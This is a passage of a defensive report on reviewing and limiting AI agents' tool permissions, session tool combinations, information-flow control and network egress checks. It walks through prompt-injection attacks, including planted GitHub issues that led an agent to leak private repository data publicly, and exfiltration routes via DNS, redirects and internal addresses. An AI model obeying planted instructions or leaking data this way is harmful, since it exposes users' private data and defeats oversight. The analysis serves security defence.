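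The figures let the approver check whether the refund limits make sense. If the 40 small refunds on an average day come to £9 each, the agent pays out £360, and a cap of £500 leaves room for a busy day. The agent saves ten hours of work a week, worth £150 at £15 an hour. One successful attack at the full £500 would cancel a little over three weeks of savings, which a company could reasonably accept. Without the cap, the worst possible loss would be unknown, and the approver could not weigh it against the savings.

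### "Needed for productivity"

Many requests for a tool give a reason like "needed for productivity". A reviewer can't dispute this, because almost any tool saves somebody some time. The same reason could be used to justify letting the agent change email addresses or delete accounts. It also names no action or amount, so the reviewer can't narrow the request, and nobody will be able to tell when the need has ended.

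The claim that the desk issues 200 small refunds a week is useful because the reviewer can check it against the refund log. If the log shows only 40, the tool would save two hours a week, and a draft may be good enough. If hardly any refund exceeds £10, the reviewer can halve the limit with little effect on the desk. If each refund takes three minutes because the refund form is badly designed, the company could fix the form instead of giving the agent write access.

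Some weak reasons sound more specific. "The vendor's integration requires full access" often means only that the vendor offers one ready-made login. That is a limit of the product, and the company's task may need only a fraction of that access. A reviewer can ask for a narrower login, or for another product if the vendor won't supply one.

### How companies run the process

Microsoft's IT and security departments have an approval process for the MCP servers that the company's own agents use. According to Microsoft, a server's owner declares which tools and actions it offers, which categories of data it touches or exports, how callers prove their identity, where the server runs and who is on call for it. Reviewers compare the server's machine-readable manifest with the approved version of these declarations. They also check that any action with side effects needs the user's consent, that access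 tokens are short-lived and that the code contains no credentials.

The reviewers then connect to the server as a client program would. They save a copy of its tool descriptions, test the server for prompt injection and confirm that it can send traffic only to approved hosts. Microsoft publishes the server in its internal catalogue once the security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews are complete. Each server has an owner and an approval record, and is reviewed again if its tool descriptions change.

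Parts of this are still plans. Microsoft recommends, but does not require, that remote servers sit behind its central gateway. It is "working toward" logging every tool call from end to end, and it describes automatically blocking unknown servers as an ideal state.

Microsoft's list of declarations covers what a server does in some detail but doesn't include a reason for needing it. That is understandable for a shared catalogue, where many teams may use one server for different tasks. But when a team connects a particular agent to a server, someone still has to ask why the agent needs it.

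Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* belongs to a workshop on "Zero Trust", an approach to security in which no user or program is trusted by default. It recommends that a company grant permissions to each agent separately when setting it up, rather than approve a server for every agent at once. Servers can come from Microsoft's catalogue, outside vendors or in-house developers, and none of these routes requires a security review by default. The guidance calls for a risk assessment of the vendor when a server comes from outside, and a review of code and architecture when it is built in-house.

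Microsoft rates the effort as low, but the rating covers only writing the policy. A company still has to decide who reviews servers, what evidence the reviewers need and how often they repeat the review, and then find time to do the reviews.

Speakeasy, which sells software for controlling AI tools, asks employees for a justification after its software blocks an agent's call. Danialy gives the vendor's account in *MCP approval workflow*. When an agent calls a tool on a server that nobody has reviewed, the software stops the call and gives the employee a link to a form for explaining why they need the server. The software also collects evidence for the reviewer, including the server's publisher, the permissions and secrets it requires, each tool's stated function and whether colleagues already use the server. The reviewer approves or refuses the request and records the reasons. An approval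 can cover one person, a team or a project, and it changes the blocking rule in the same step, so the employee can retry the call. The reasons for a refusal stay on file for the next person who asks.

This avoids a common failure in which one person approves a limit and another forgets to configure it. But the limits Danialy describes concern who may use a server. He mentions no way to restrict which of its tools they call or how large a refund can be, and no end date for an approval. The software checks daily whether an approved server has changed the permissions or credentials it requests, though Danialy acknowledges that a server can start behaving differently without any visible change in these.

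The timing may also encourage poor justifications. An employee stuck halfway through a task will probably write "I need this to finish my work", which is true but tells the reviewer almost nothing. If the request is for a write tool, the reviewer should send it back for the missing details, even though the employee is waiting.

### When a business need should not be enough

A pressing business need can lead reviewers to accept a risk that nobody has reduced. Maryland prevents this in one case by banning fixed keys for servers that can write. The state's security office cannot approve such a server if it offers only fixed keys, "regardless of business need". One reason for the ban, according to Bhatt, is that the consequences of a compromised key on a write-capable tool are irreversible.

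The PCI council is less strict about insecure network services, which a company may keep if it documents the need and adds protection. Maryland also allows exceptions in other areas. It accepts fixed keys on read-only servers under certain conditions, and its security office can exempt a personal device from a general ban, in writing and case by case. The state apparently considers no conditions sufficient to allow a fixed key on a server that can write.

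A flat refusal is too strict for some tools. A fixed key that works from a single network address and can only issue refunds of up to £20 exposes a company to less harm than an OAuth token with full control of every account. But with a flat refusal, the reviewer doesn't have to judge on the spot whether a promised safeguard will work when a senior colleague insists that a project can't wait. The company loses a few tools that would have been safe enough, but it avoids approving dangerous ones under pressure. Flat refusal is most attractive when the company could neither reverse the harm nor cap it.

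For the support agent, changing the email address on an account is an action of this kind, because it can give an attacker control of the whole account and involves no amount that the company could cap. The support desk may get hundreds of these requests a week, but customers can make the change themselves after signing in, or ask an employee who checks their identity first. The company should not give the agent a tool for this, however much time it would save.

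### Do the records become paperwork?

In large organisations, written justifications go wrong in predictable ways. Requesters copy the wording that got the last tool approved. An approver with forty forms to read signs them all. At the six-monthly review, renewing everything is quickest and least likely to bring complaints. The record may also give a refund limit of £20 while the payment system accepts £2,000, because a developer raised the limit for a test and never lowered it.

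None of the published accounts measures how written justifications affect the number of incidents. Microsoft reports faster reviews and incident resolution but gives no figures, and it changed so much at once that the effect of the records would be hard to isolate. Danialy gives no incident figures for Speakeasy's product either. The PCI council justifies its rule by arguing that attackers often get in through unused or insecure services, and that a company that knows which services it needs can close the others. Even a comparison between organisations with and without such records could mislead, since those that keep careful records probably take more care over the rest of their security too.

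The best reply to the paperwork objection is that a company can turn much of the record into settings. In the refund example, the payment system enforces the limits of £20, £200 and £500, and the login stops working on the day the grant ends, so the agent loses the permission even if everyone has forgotten about the tool by the end of January. PCI assessors look for this connection when they compare the approved list with the live settings. Under Requirement 1.2.8 of the PCI Security Standards Council, companies must also protect the files that configure their network controls from unauthorised access and keep them consistent with the active configuration.

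A written justification does little to stop a misled agent if no technical control enforces its limits. It may still help an investigator find out who accepted the risk, but only after the agent has, for example, issued an improper refund.

Settings can't replace the whole record, however. The payment system can block a refund of £21 that no employee has approved, but the owner has to keep checking whether parcels were late and whether the desk still needs the agent to issue refunds. A setting also doesn't show why someone chose it, which is how firewalls accumulated so many rules that nobody dared to delete. If the record names Helen Marsh and the late parcels, an administrator who finds the refund login in use a year later can ask her whether the desk still needs it, and remove it the same day if it doesn't.

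## The case for deciding by the combination of tools

The refund record for the support agent requires a new review if anyone adds a tool to the agent, even if the refund tool is unchanged, because a new tool can give an attacker a use for the old ones. Whoever adds `fetch_url` six months later may not know that the agent already has `read_account`. If risk depends on the combination of tools, reviewers should judge what the agent can do in a whole session (one run that starts with an empty context).

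### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

The theft needs untrusted content to bring in the attacker's instruction, private data for the attacker to take, and external communication to send it out. If the designer removes any one of the three, this kind of theft fails even if the model obeys every planted instruction. Willison has less confidence in products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through.

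Many ordinary tools have at least one of these properties, and an inbox has two, since it holds private mail and accepts mail from strangers. Between April 2023 and June 2025, researchers found flaws that allowed this kind of theft in more than a dozen products on Willison's list, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the way data got out. But a vendor can fix only its own product. A user who connects one company's inbox tool to another company's web tool creates a combination that neither company has examined.

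### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. An attacker who wants the support agent to pay a false refund doesn't need to get any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the third property to include changing things. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

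- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent should not work on its own. At a minimum, a person should approve its actions, or the company should have another reliable way to check them.

Meta shows how a designer could apply the rule to an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment that holds no real data. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft. All three designs block the theft, but they are not equally useful. The first may miss mail from new customers, and the second can't manage the real inbox.

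Designers can sometimes restrict a property without removing the tool. In Meta's example, a travel assistant can search the web but opens only addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones it has put together itself. The same restriction would stop the support agent from opening a web address to which it had added a customer's details.

### Adding up the properties of a session

Software can apply the rule with very little arithmetic. Let P(t) be the set of properties that a tool t brings, and let S be the set of tools in a session. The session's properties are the union of its tools' properties:

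P(S) = ⋃ P(t), for every t in S

The software flags the session if P(S) = {A, B, C}.

In the support example, `read_ticket` brings A, because customers write the tickets, and `read_account` brings B. `update_account` brings B and C, because it changes records in a sensitive system. `fetch_url` brings A and C, because it returns text from strangers and sends out the address it requests. Pairs of these tools give the following results:

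| Tools in the session | Union | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket`, `read_account` | {A, B} | Incomplete | Passes |
| `read_ticket`, `fetch_url` | {A, C} | Incomplete | Passes |
| `read_ticket`, `update_account` | {A, B, C} | Incomplete, as neither tool sends data outside | Flagged |
| `read_account`, `fetch_url` | {A, B, C} | Complete | Flagged |

Both tools in the last row are read-only, so GitLab would run them by default without asking anyone. The union shows the danger because it records what each tool contributes to an attack.

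Reviewers can cover the more than a million combinations of twenty tools by labeling each tool's properties once. The software then works out the union of those properties whenever someone starts a session. Adding a tool can never remove a property, so a flagged session stays flagged until someone removes or restricts a tool.

Now suppose that the company gets these tools from two MCP servers. In March, a reviewer approves the company's own records server, which offers only `read_account`, because it stays inside the network and can't change anything. In June, a different reviewer approves a web server that offers only `fetch_url`, because it holds no company data. Each reviewer is right about their own server, since the records server has {B}, the web server has {A, C}, and both pass the Rule of Two. But when an employee connects both to the same agent, the session has all three properties.

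The Model Context Protocol blog draws the same conclusion, calling risk "a property of the session, not of any single server". It describes a demonstration in which researchers planted an instruction in a Google Calendar event. A calendar server brought the text into the session, and a separate tool for running code on the user's computer let the agent act on it.

A register of approved servers can't catch this, because it doesn't record which ones an employee will use together. The check has to run when someone assembles the session. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that runs this check for a fictional company, whose policy forbids an agent to combine permission to read the database with permission to send external email or make web requests. If a task appears to need both, the system removes the external permission.

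The result is reliable only if each tool is labelled correctly. `read_account` gives a session only B if the company's staff write everything in an account. If customers can fill in a free-text field, it also gives the session A, and a session with only `read_account` and a refund tool has all three properties. MCP's existing labels help only a little because none marks private data, but GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels.

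### One grant for public and private code

In May 2025, security researchers showed that a single trusted server can bring all three properties. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone can report a problem on a public repository by opening an issue, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and propose changes for a user. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's own account, so the agent can reach private repositories as well as public ones.

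Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that the company staged on a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones containing personal information. The researchers planted an instruction in an issue on the public repository. Then, acting as the owner, they asked an agent running on Claude 4 Opus to look at that repository's open issues. The agent read the planted instruction, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

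Nobody had tampered with the server, and its code worked as designed. Each call, such as reading an issue, opening a private file or proposing a change, was one the owner might want on another day. The harm came from combining them in one session. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server.

Invariant Labs sells software that detects such attacks, and it tested its own account with a model that is now old, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed today. It is much better evidence of what the permission allows. A newer model may refuse the planted instruction more often, but the login can still access private repositories and publish to public ones.

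Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also offers a rule that limits each session to one repository by blocking any call that names a different repository from an earlier call. In a session on the public game, the agent has A and C but no private data. In a session on a private repository, it has B and C but reads no text from strangers, unless a colleague has pasted in a customer's bug report. The drawback is that the agent can no longer copy a fix from one project to another.

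### Tracking what has entered the conversation

The union ignores the order of tool calls in a session, which can matter. Meta allows an agent to start by browsing the web and then switch permanently to internal systems, with outside communication turned off. The union over that session is {A, B, C}, yet no private data can leave, because the agent loses outside communication before it reads any. The reverse order would be dangerous, since private data would still be in the conversation when the agent went online.

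Untrusted text and private data stay in the conversation after the agent reads them, whereas a write or a send matters only when the call is made. Software can therefore record what has entered the conversation and restrict later calls accordingly. This is called taint tracking, and it is part of information-flow control, an older branch of computer security.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES on this principle at Microsoft. It gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The confidentiality label can be the set of people allowed to read the data. When the software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

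- T combined with U gives U.
- Readers R₁ combined with readers R₂ gives R₁ ∩ R₂, the people in both sets.

For example, if support staff and the customer may read an order, and support staff and the finance team may read a fraud report, only support staff may read a summary of both.

Suppose an employee asks the support agent to deal with a ticket about a late parcel. Basic taint tracking would work as follows:

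1. The software labels the employee's request as trusted and readable by anyone.
2. The agent calls `read_ticket`. The software labels the result untrusted, and the whole conversation becomes untrusted when the text enters it.
3. The agent calls `read_account`. Only the support staff and the customer may read the result, so the conversation's readers shrink to those people.
4. The model proposes its next call. The software gives this call the conversation's labels, because it can't tell which parts of the text influenced the model.
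5. The software checks the labels before running the call. It refuses a refund, because a consequential action requires a trusted conversation. It also refuses to fetch a page from an attacker's site, because the site's owner is not among the permitted readers.

The software checks the labels in ordinary code, so the wording of a ticket can't overturn a refusal, however persuasive it is. The labels can also persist after the session ends. If the agent copies a planted instruction into an account's notes field, FIDES's design marks that field as untrusted for whoever reads it next. A union computed separately for each session would not reflect this unless someone had relabelled the tool.

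Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this may not stop someone who can see the order of the agent's calls from learning a little. If the agent contacts a debt collector's site only for customers in arrears, the contact alone reveals that a customer is in arrears, even if the request contains no account data.

For outgoing requests, a company could use a milder rule. *SPIDES* (2026), which adapts this approach to agents that use a web browser, has a separate rule for tools that only send data. It blocks a call only when the conversation contains both untrusted text that could have influenced the call and data the recipients aren't allowed to read. This amounts to applying the lethal trifecta to a single call.

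### How FIDES gets work done

Step 2 would prevent a support desk's agent from ever issuing a refund, because every task begins with a ticket and the conversation would always be untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents. For example, an employee could have the agent forward a ticket to a colleague, and an instruction planted in the ticket would never reach the planning model.

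For tasks that depend on what the text says, the planning model can query a second model that has no tools and can be limited to answering yes or no. The query might be whether the ticket is a complaint about a late parcel, and the company's policy could allow a refund if the answer is yes. An attacker can still force a yes, but that answer can't specify another customer or a larger amount. Costa and colleagues describe this feature but left it out of their tests because few of the test tasks needed it.

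FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a widely used set of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, with attacks planted in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, not counting cases that the benchmark had misjudged. No attack succeeded against FIDES with its rules switched on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, so most of the protection against those remaining attacks came from the rules rather than the model's judgment.

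The rules also stopped a good deal of legitimate work. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agent, no rules** | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| **Ordinary agent, with rules** | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| **FIDES, with rules** | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

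With the four settings weighted equally, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% under the same rules. Costa and colleagues call the loss modest, which seems to understate a fall of 34 points. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the rules grew from 8 points to 16. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, and a better model should make fewer such mistakes. Others were by design, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

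The score of zero also depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. A company doesn't know this, and an attack through a field it had wrongly marked as trusted would get past the integrity rule.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the data, and writes a short program that sets out every step in advance. A quarantined model, which has no tools, does any reading the program needs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those tags against the company's policy before each tool call. A planted instruction may change the text of a summary or decide which of two planned branches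 the program takes, but it can't add a step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks.

Later tests found a larger drop in task completion. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks in which one agent directs several others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss tended to be smaller for more capable models, but for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it was still 13.4 points, or more than one task in eight, which is a lot for a business to give up.

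They also found that agents that are secure individually can be insecure when combined, much like the two MCP servers. In their demonstration, a directing agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie. All three ran CaMeL. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address, which the first two agents treated as data and ignored. But the directing agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user, so the messaging agent emailed the summary to the attacker as well as sending it to Julie. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this with a version called multi-CaMeL, which passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached.

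On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The tests included no policies on where data could go, so the figures show only the benefit of fixing the steps in advance.

Two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9%. Without any protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. A company that uses a current model might ask why it should give up 13 points of completed work to stop attacks that rarely or never succeed.

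But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can adapt. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences and kept adjusting their attempts. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Those defences relied on prompts, training or filters, so the result doesn't apply to CaMeL, but it is a good reason to be cautious about GPT-5.5's perfect score.

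Several 2026 systems are designed to recover the lost work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents ELBA, which lets a secondary model call tools but restricts those calls once the model has read untrusted data. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies switched on. The test can't show which system is safer, because both resisted all 105 attacks even without policies.

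In basic taint tracking, one untrusted sentence taints every later call, including calls it did not influence. *Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs actually flow into a call and keeps only their labels. Under a rule like FIDES's, it let through none of 34 attack calls. It kept the labels in almost all attack cases, but not all, so a company that uses such estimates gives up some certainty to get fewer false refusals.

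### Objections to the Rule of Two

Taint tracking needs special software and labelled data, so many companies will have to start with the simpler rule, which has some well-known gaps.

An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. Meta's original diagram marked every pair as "safe", including untrusted input with the ability to change things. Willison, who otherwise likes the rule, objected that this pair can cause damage even if the agent sees nothing private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that B covers any sensitive system, not just private data. An agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

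With Ayzenberg's answer the rule still holds, but it means something different for write tools. A tool that can alter anything important, such as `update_account`, gives the agent both B and C. Developers can then no longer choose which two of the three to allow, and the agent can't use that tool on its own in a session with text from strangers. Developers who know only the slogan may think they have more freedom.

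The rule also doesn't cover the agent's own errors, such as deleting the wrong customer's account. Meta lists mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve, and *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that an agent with all three properties can cause harm while simply following its task.

A company worried about accidental leaks would need a stricter test that doesn't depend on untrusted text. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes one. The test gives a chain of tools the highest data classification of any tool in it, and rejects the chain if it combines confidential data with an external-facing tool. This would stop an agent from accidentally pasting a customer's details into a search engine, but it would also stop the support agent from looking up a parcel on a courier's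 site after reading an account.

Many people will find even the Rule of Two too strict. An assistant that answers email needs to read messages from strangers, see private correspondence and send replies. Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want will be hard to fit within the rule, such as background work where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

Meta answers these criticisms by saying that the rule is a minimum bar for preventing the worst results of prompt injection, not a sufficient standard of security. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other established principles. This is a fair answer to the charge that the rule leaves things out, but it doesn't help a company whose agent can't meet the minimum and still do its job.

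The support agent is in that position. Its record lets it issue refunds of up to £20 without approval after reading a ticket that a customer wrote. The session has all three properties, so under Meta's rule an employee would have to approve about 200 small refunds a week. The rule ignores amounts, so it applies equally to a capped refund tool and one that can empty the company's account.

The company could reasonably make an exception here, because the payment system caps the agent's own refunds at £500 a day and the record names someone who accepts that loss. The same exception would be much harder to justify for an agent that has both `fetch_url` and `read_account`, because a daily limit can't recover customer data once it has left the company's systems.

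## The case for a network boundary, and how outbound access is reviewed

If the support agent has both `read_account` and `fetch_url`, the company's last chance to stop a theft is when the request for the attacker's page reaches the network. A firewall that allows traffic only to two couriers will block the request, regardless of what the ticket told the agent to do or how the tool is labeled. Supporters of a network boundary want the company to rely on this block and consider labels and instructions useful information, but not guarantees.

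### Why instructions can't guarantee anything

Even if the company tells the agent never to send customer data to third parties, the agent might still send it. Silverlock accepts that such instructions help shape a model's behaviour, but the model can obey text planted in the data it reads or make an unsafe call on its own. In Silverlock's words, "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Software that tries to judge the agent's intent has a similar weakness, because the attacker's text also shapes the evidence the software uses.

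Attackers can also keep trying. Suppose the model follows a planted instruction once in a hundred attempts. If an attacker opens 300 tickets and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A real attacker might do worse, because somebody may notice the strange tickets, or better, by rewording the instruction after each failure. A firewall checks every destination against the same allowlist, so repeating a request to an unlisted server doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

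A check in the harness is more reliable than an instruction because it is ordinary code, but it covers only the calls that pass through it. In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. It explains that this limit matters for coding agents because they run the programs they write. The harness can inspect the command that starts a script, but it can't monitor or control what the script then does, so an attacker can use an approved tool to reach a forbidden one. Controls in the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. The support agent doesn't run code, so this argument matters less for it until someone gives it a tool that does.

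Silverlock recommends checks in both the harness and the network. The harness can distinguish reads from updates and limit a call's arguments, and the network can still block a destination if a bug in the harness lets the call through.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover false refunds, which never cross the boundary, and it fails if traffic can bypass the boundary or an attacker has taken over an approved destination, as Silverlock acknowledges.

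### What NVIDIA and the NSA recommend

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for agents that run code:

- Block network access except to known-good destinations. This prevents data theft, and it also stops an attacker from opening a remote connection to the machine and exploring it.
- Block writes to files outside the folder in which the agent is working, since the computer runs some of those files automatically.
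- Block writes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.

The third control protects the first because configuration files can contain commands that start MCP servers or other programs, often outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit these files may be able to give itself an unrestricted connection. The red team therefore wants a person to edit these files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit.

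For network access, the team recommends short allowlists for known needs, manual approval for any other connection, and a company-wide list of forbidden destinations that users can't override.

The NSA's guidance of May 2026 is more specific about what to allow. It recommends routing outside connections through a filtering proxy, which forwards or refuses the agent's traffic, or through a product that detects data leaks. The company should configure either one with "specific resource URLs and access methods". Such a rule might let the agent read one page on a courier's site but not submit anything there. The NSA also prefers a local MCP server for private data. It recommends regularly scanning the network for MCP servers with open outbound paths, because staff may have started servers that nobody reviewed.

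NVIDIA has also published a design for companies that run many agents. According to NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, three independent layers must all permit an action. The network must allow the destination, the service must accept the credentials, and the company's policy must allow that class of action on that service. A separate proxy holds the credentials, so the agent never sees them. Applied to the support agent, the design might give these results:

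| Attempted action | Network reach | Credentials | Action class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page from an attacker's server | Refused | None needed | Reading allowed | Refused |
| Ask a courier for a parcel's status with an expired key | Allowed | Refused | Reading allowed | Refused |
| Change the email address on an account | Allowed | Refused, as the login only issues refunds | Refused | Refused |
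| Draft a refund for an employee to approve | Allowed | Allowed | Drafting allowed | Runs |

Only the first row depends on the network boundary, so a company that relied on the boundary alone would leave the rest open. For the public internet, NVIDIA's baseline is "Explicit allowlist only; no generic outbound", which rules out the support desk's original version of `fetch_url`.

The two NVIDIA documents differ on what should happen when an agent needs to connect to a new destination. The red team's guidance lets a user approve the connection. NVIDIA's *Reference Architecture* doesn't let the user or the agent request a new destination while the agent is running, so an administrator has to change the list of allowed destinations. The stricter rule suits a support desk better, because an employee handling a ticket has little basis for judging an unfamiliar address. A programmer who needs an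 obscure library when no administrator is available may reasonably prefer user approval.

NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model* assumes that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. It lists three controls that would remain in the first phase of the rollout: the network allowlist, human review of writes, and audit logs. The reasoning is sound, but none of these documents reports how many attacks the controls have stopped. NVIDIA and Cloudflare, Silverlock's employer, also supply the kind of software they recommend. The NSA has no product to sell, so its similar advice deserves somewhat more weight.

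### What each checkpoint can see

A web request passes several points where software can stop it. The tool itself can check the address first. Docker's fetch tool, for instance, takes a list of hosts (the named machines that serve websites) and rejects any other before it makes a network call. A firewall set to default deny then refuses all traffic that no rule permits. A name server translates the host's name into a numeric address, and a proxy may forward the request. Each point sees a different part of it:

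| Checkpoint | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool or harness** | The whole address and every other argument | Traffic from scripts and from other tools |
| **Firewall** | The numeric address and port | The page, and which site it is on if several share an address |
| **Name server** | The name that a program looks up | Connections straight to a numeric address |
| **Proxy that relays encrypted traffic** | Usually the host's name and the amount of data | The page, the method and the contents |
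| **Proxy that decrypts traffic** | The whole request and reply | Data the agent has disguised, and what the destination does with it |

*Name resolution* can leak data before any connection exists. If a misled agent looks up `jane-smith.attacker.example`, the query carries the customer's name to the attacker's name server, even though the firewall would block the connection. NVIDIA's red team recommends letting agents use only designated name servers. This prevents the leak only if those servers also refuse to look up names that aren't on the allowlist. Otherwise they forward the query to the attacker's server.

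A proxy can check which program is making a request as well as where the request is going. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes such a proxy in OpenShell, the company's software for running agents in a sandbox. The proxy allows a connection only if the program and the destination match the same rule. Permission for the package installer therefore doesn't extend to a script that an attacker got the agent to write.

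Every web request also has a *method*, such as GET to ask for a page or POST to submit data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains how developers can restrict Codex, the company's coding agent, to GET and two similar methods. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a GET request can still carry data in its URL.

Redirects can defeat a check that looks only at the first address. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's. A proxy catches this if it also carries the second request, because it compares the new host with the list. A check inside the tool has to run again after every redirect.

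*Internal addresses* need a separate block, because an attacker may want the agent to fetch something from inside the company. On many cloud servers, any program that requests the address 169.254.169.254 can obtain the server's credentials. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance covers a version of this attack in which a malicious MCP server supplies the address during sign-in. It recommends blocking private and local addresses, and using tested software for the check, since attackers can write the same address in unusual forms that a homemade check won't recognise.

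An attacker can also make a hostname point to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one moments later. To prevent this, the software should connect to the same IP address it checked. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, OpenShell's proxy looks up the hostname after a rule has allowed it and rejects the connection if the resulting address is internal.

### Encrypted traffic and remote servers

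Most websites encrypt their traffic, so a proxy that only relays it can't enforce the NSA's rules on specific pages and methods. To enforce them, the proxy has to decrypt each request, check it and encrypt it again. OpenShell does this by default for web services, and GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* needs decryption for any rule about the part of a URL after the hostname. Some services require the caller's own certificate for each connection. An administrator has to turn decryption off for those services, and the proxy then relays their traffic without inspecting it.

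A proxy that decrypts traffic can read every password and customer record that passes through it, so the company has to protect the proxy as carefully as the database. The proxy can still miss sensitive data. If an attacker gets the agent to scramble a name and address into something that looks like a tracking number, a rule that searches for names won't find them.

A remote MCP server causes a different problem, because the dangerous request may start on somebody else's network. Suppose the company uses a supplier's server to fetch web pages. The company's proxy handles only an approved connection to the supplier. The supplier's server then contacts the attacker's site, and that request never passes through the company's firewall. Silverlock treats such a server as a separate boundary, with its own outbound access to control.

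With a hosted agent, the company may not see even the first connection. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* distinguishes between MCP servers that the agent contacts from the customer's environment and those it contacts from OpenAI's own service. Two tools in one product can also take different routes. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains that, in a version of its desktop application, the model provider runs web searches, while the sandbox's allowlist governs page fetches. An agent that put a customer's details into a search would therefore send them by a route the allowlist doesn't cover.

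Even a firewall built for agents may not cover all outbound traffic. GitHub states that the firewall for its Copilot coding agent applies only to processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, and not to MCP servers or set-up steps.

### The steps of an egress review

An egress review applies these checks to a particular tool before anyone approves it. The order matters because each step depends on the answers to earlier ones.

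The reviewer starts by listing every destination and who connects to it. Documentation is often incomplete, and OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error. A practical method is to run the tool in a test environment that blocks all connections, then check which ones were refused. GitHub's firewall reports each blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The list should include hosts that the tool contacts only to sign in, load images or follow redirects. It should also include anything the tool contacts during set-up, since Codex, for example, gives set-up scripts full internet access even when the agent has none. If a supplier makes the connection, the supplier has to show what limits it applies.

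Next, the reviewer states what data may go to each destination. The description should be specific enough to check against a log, such as "one tracking number" rather than "order data". The reviewer should then compare the permitted data with everything in the agent's context, because a misled agent could send any of it. The safest assumption is that the destination keeps what it receives.

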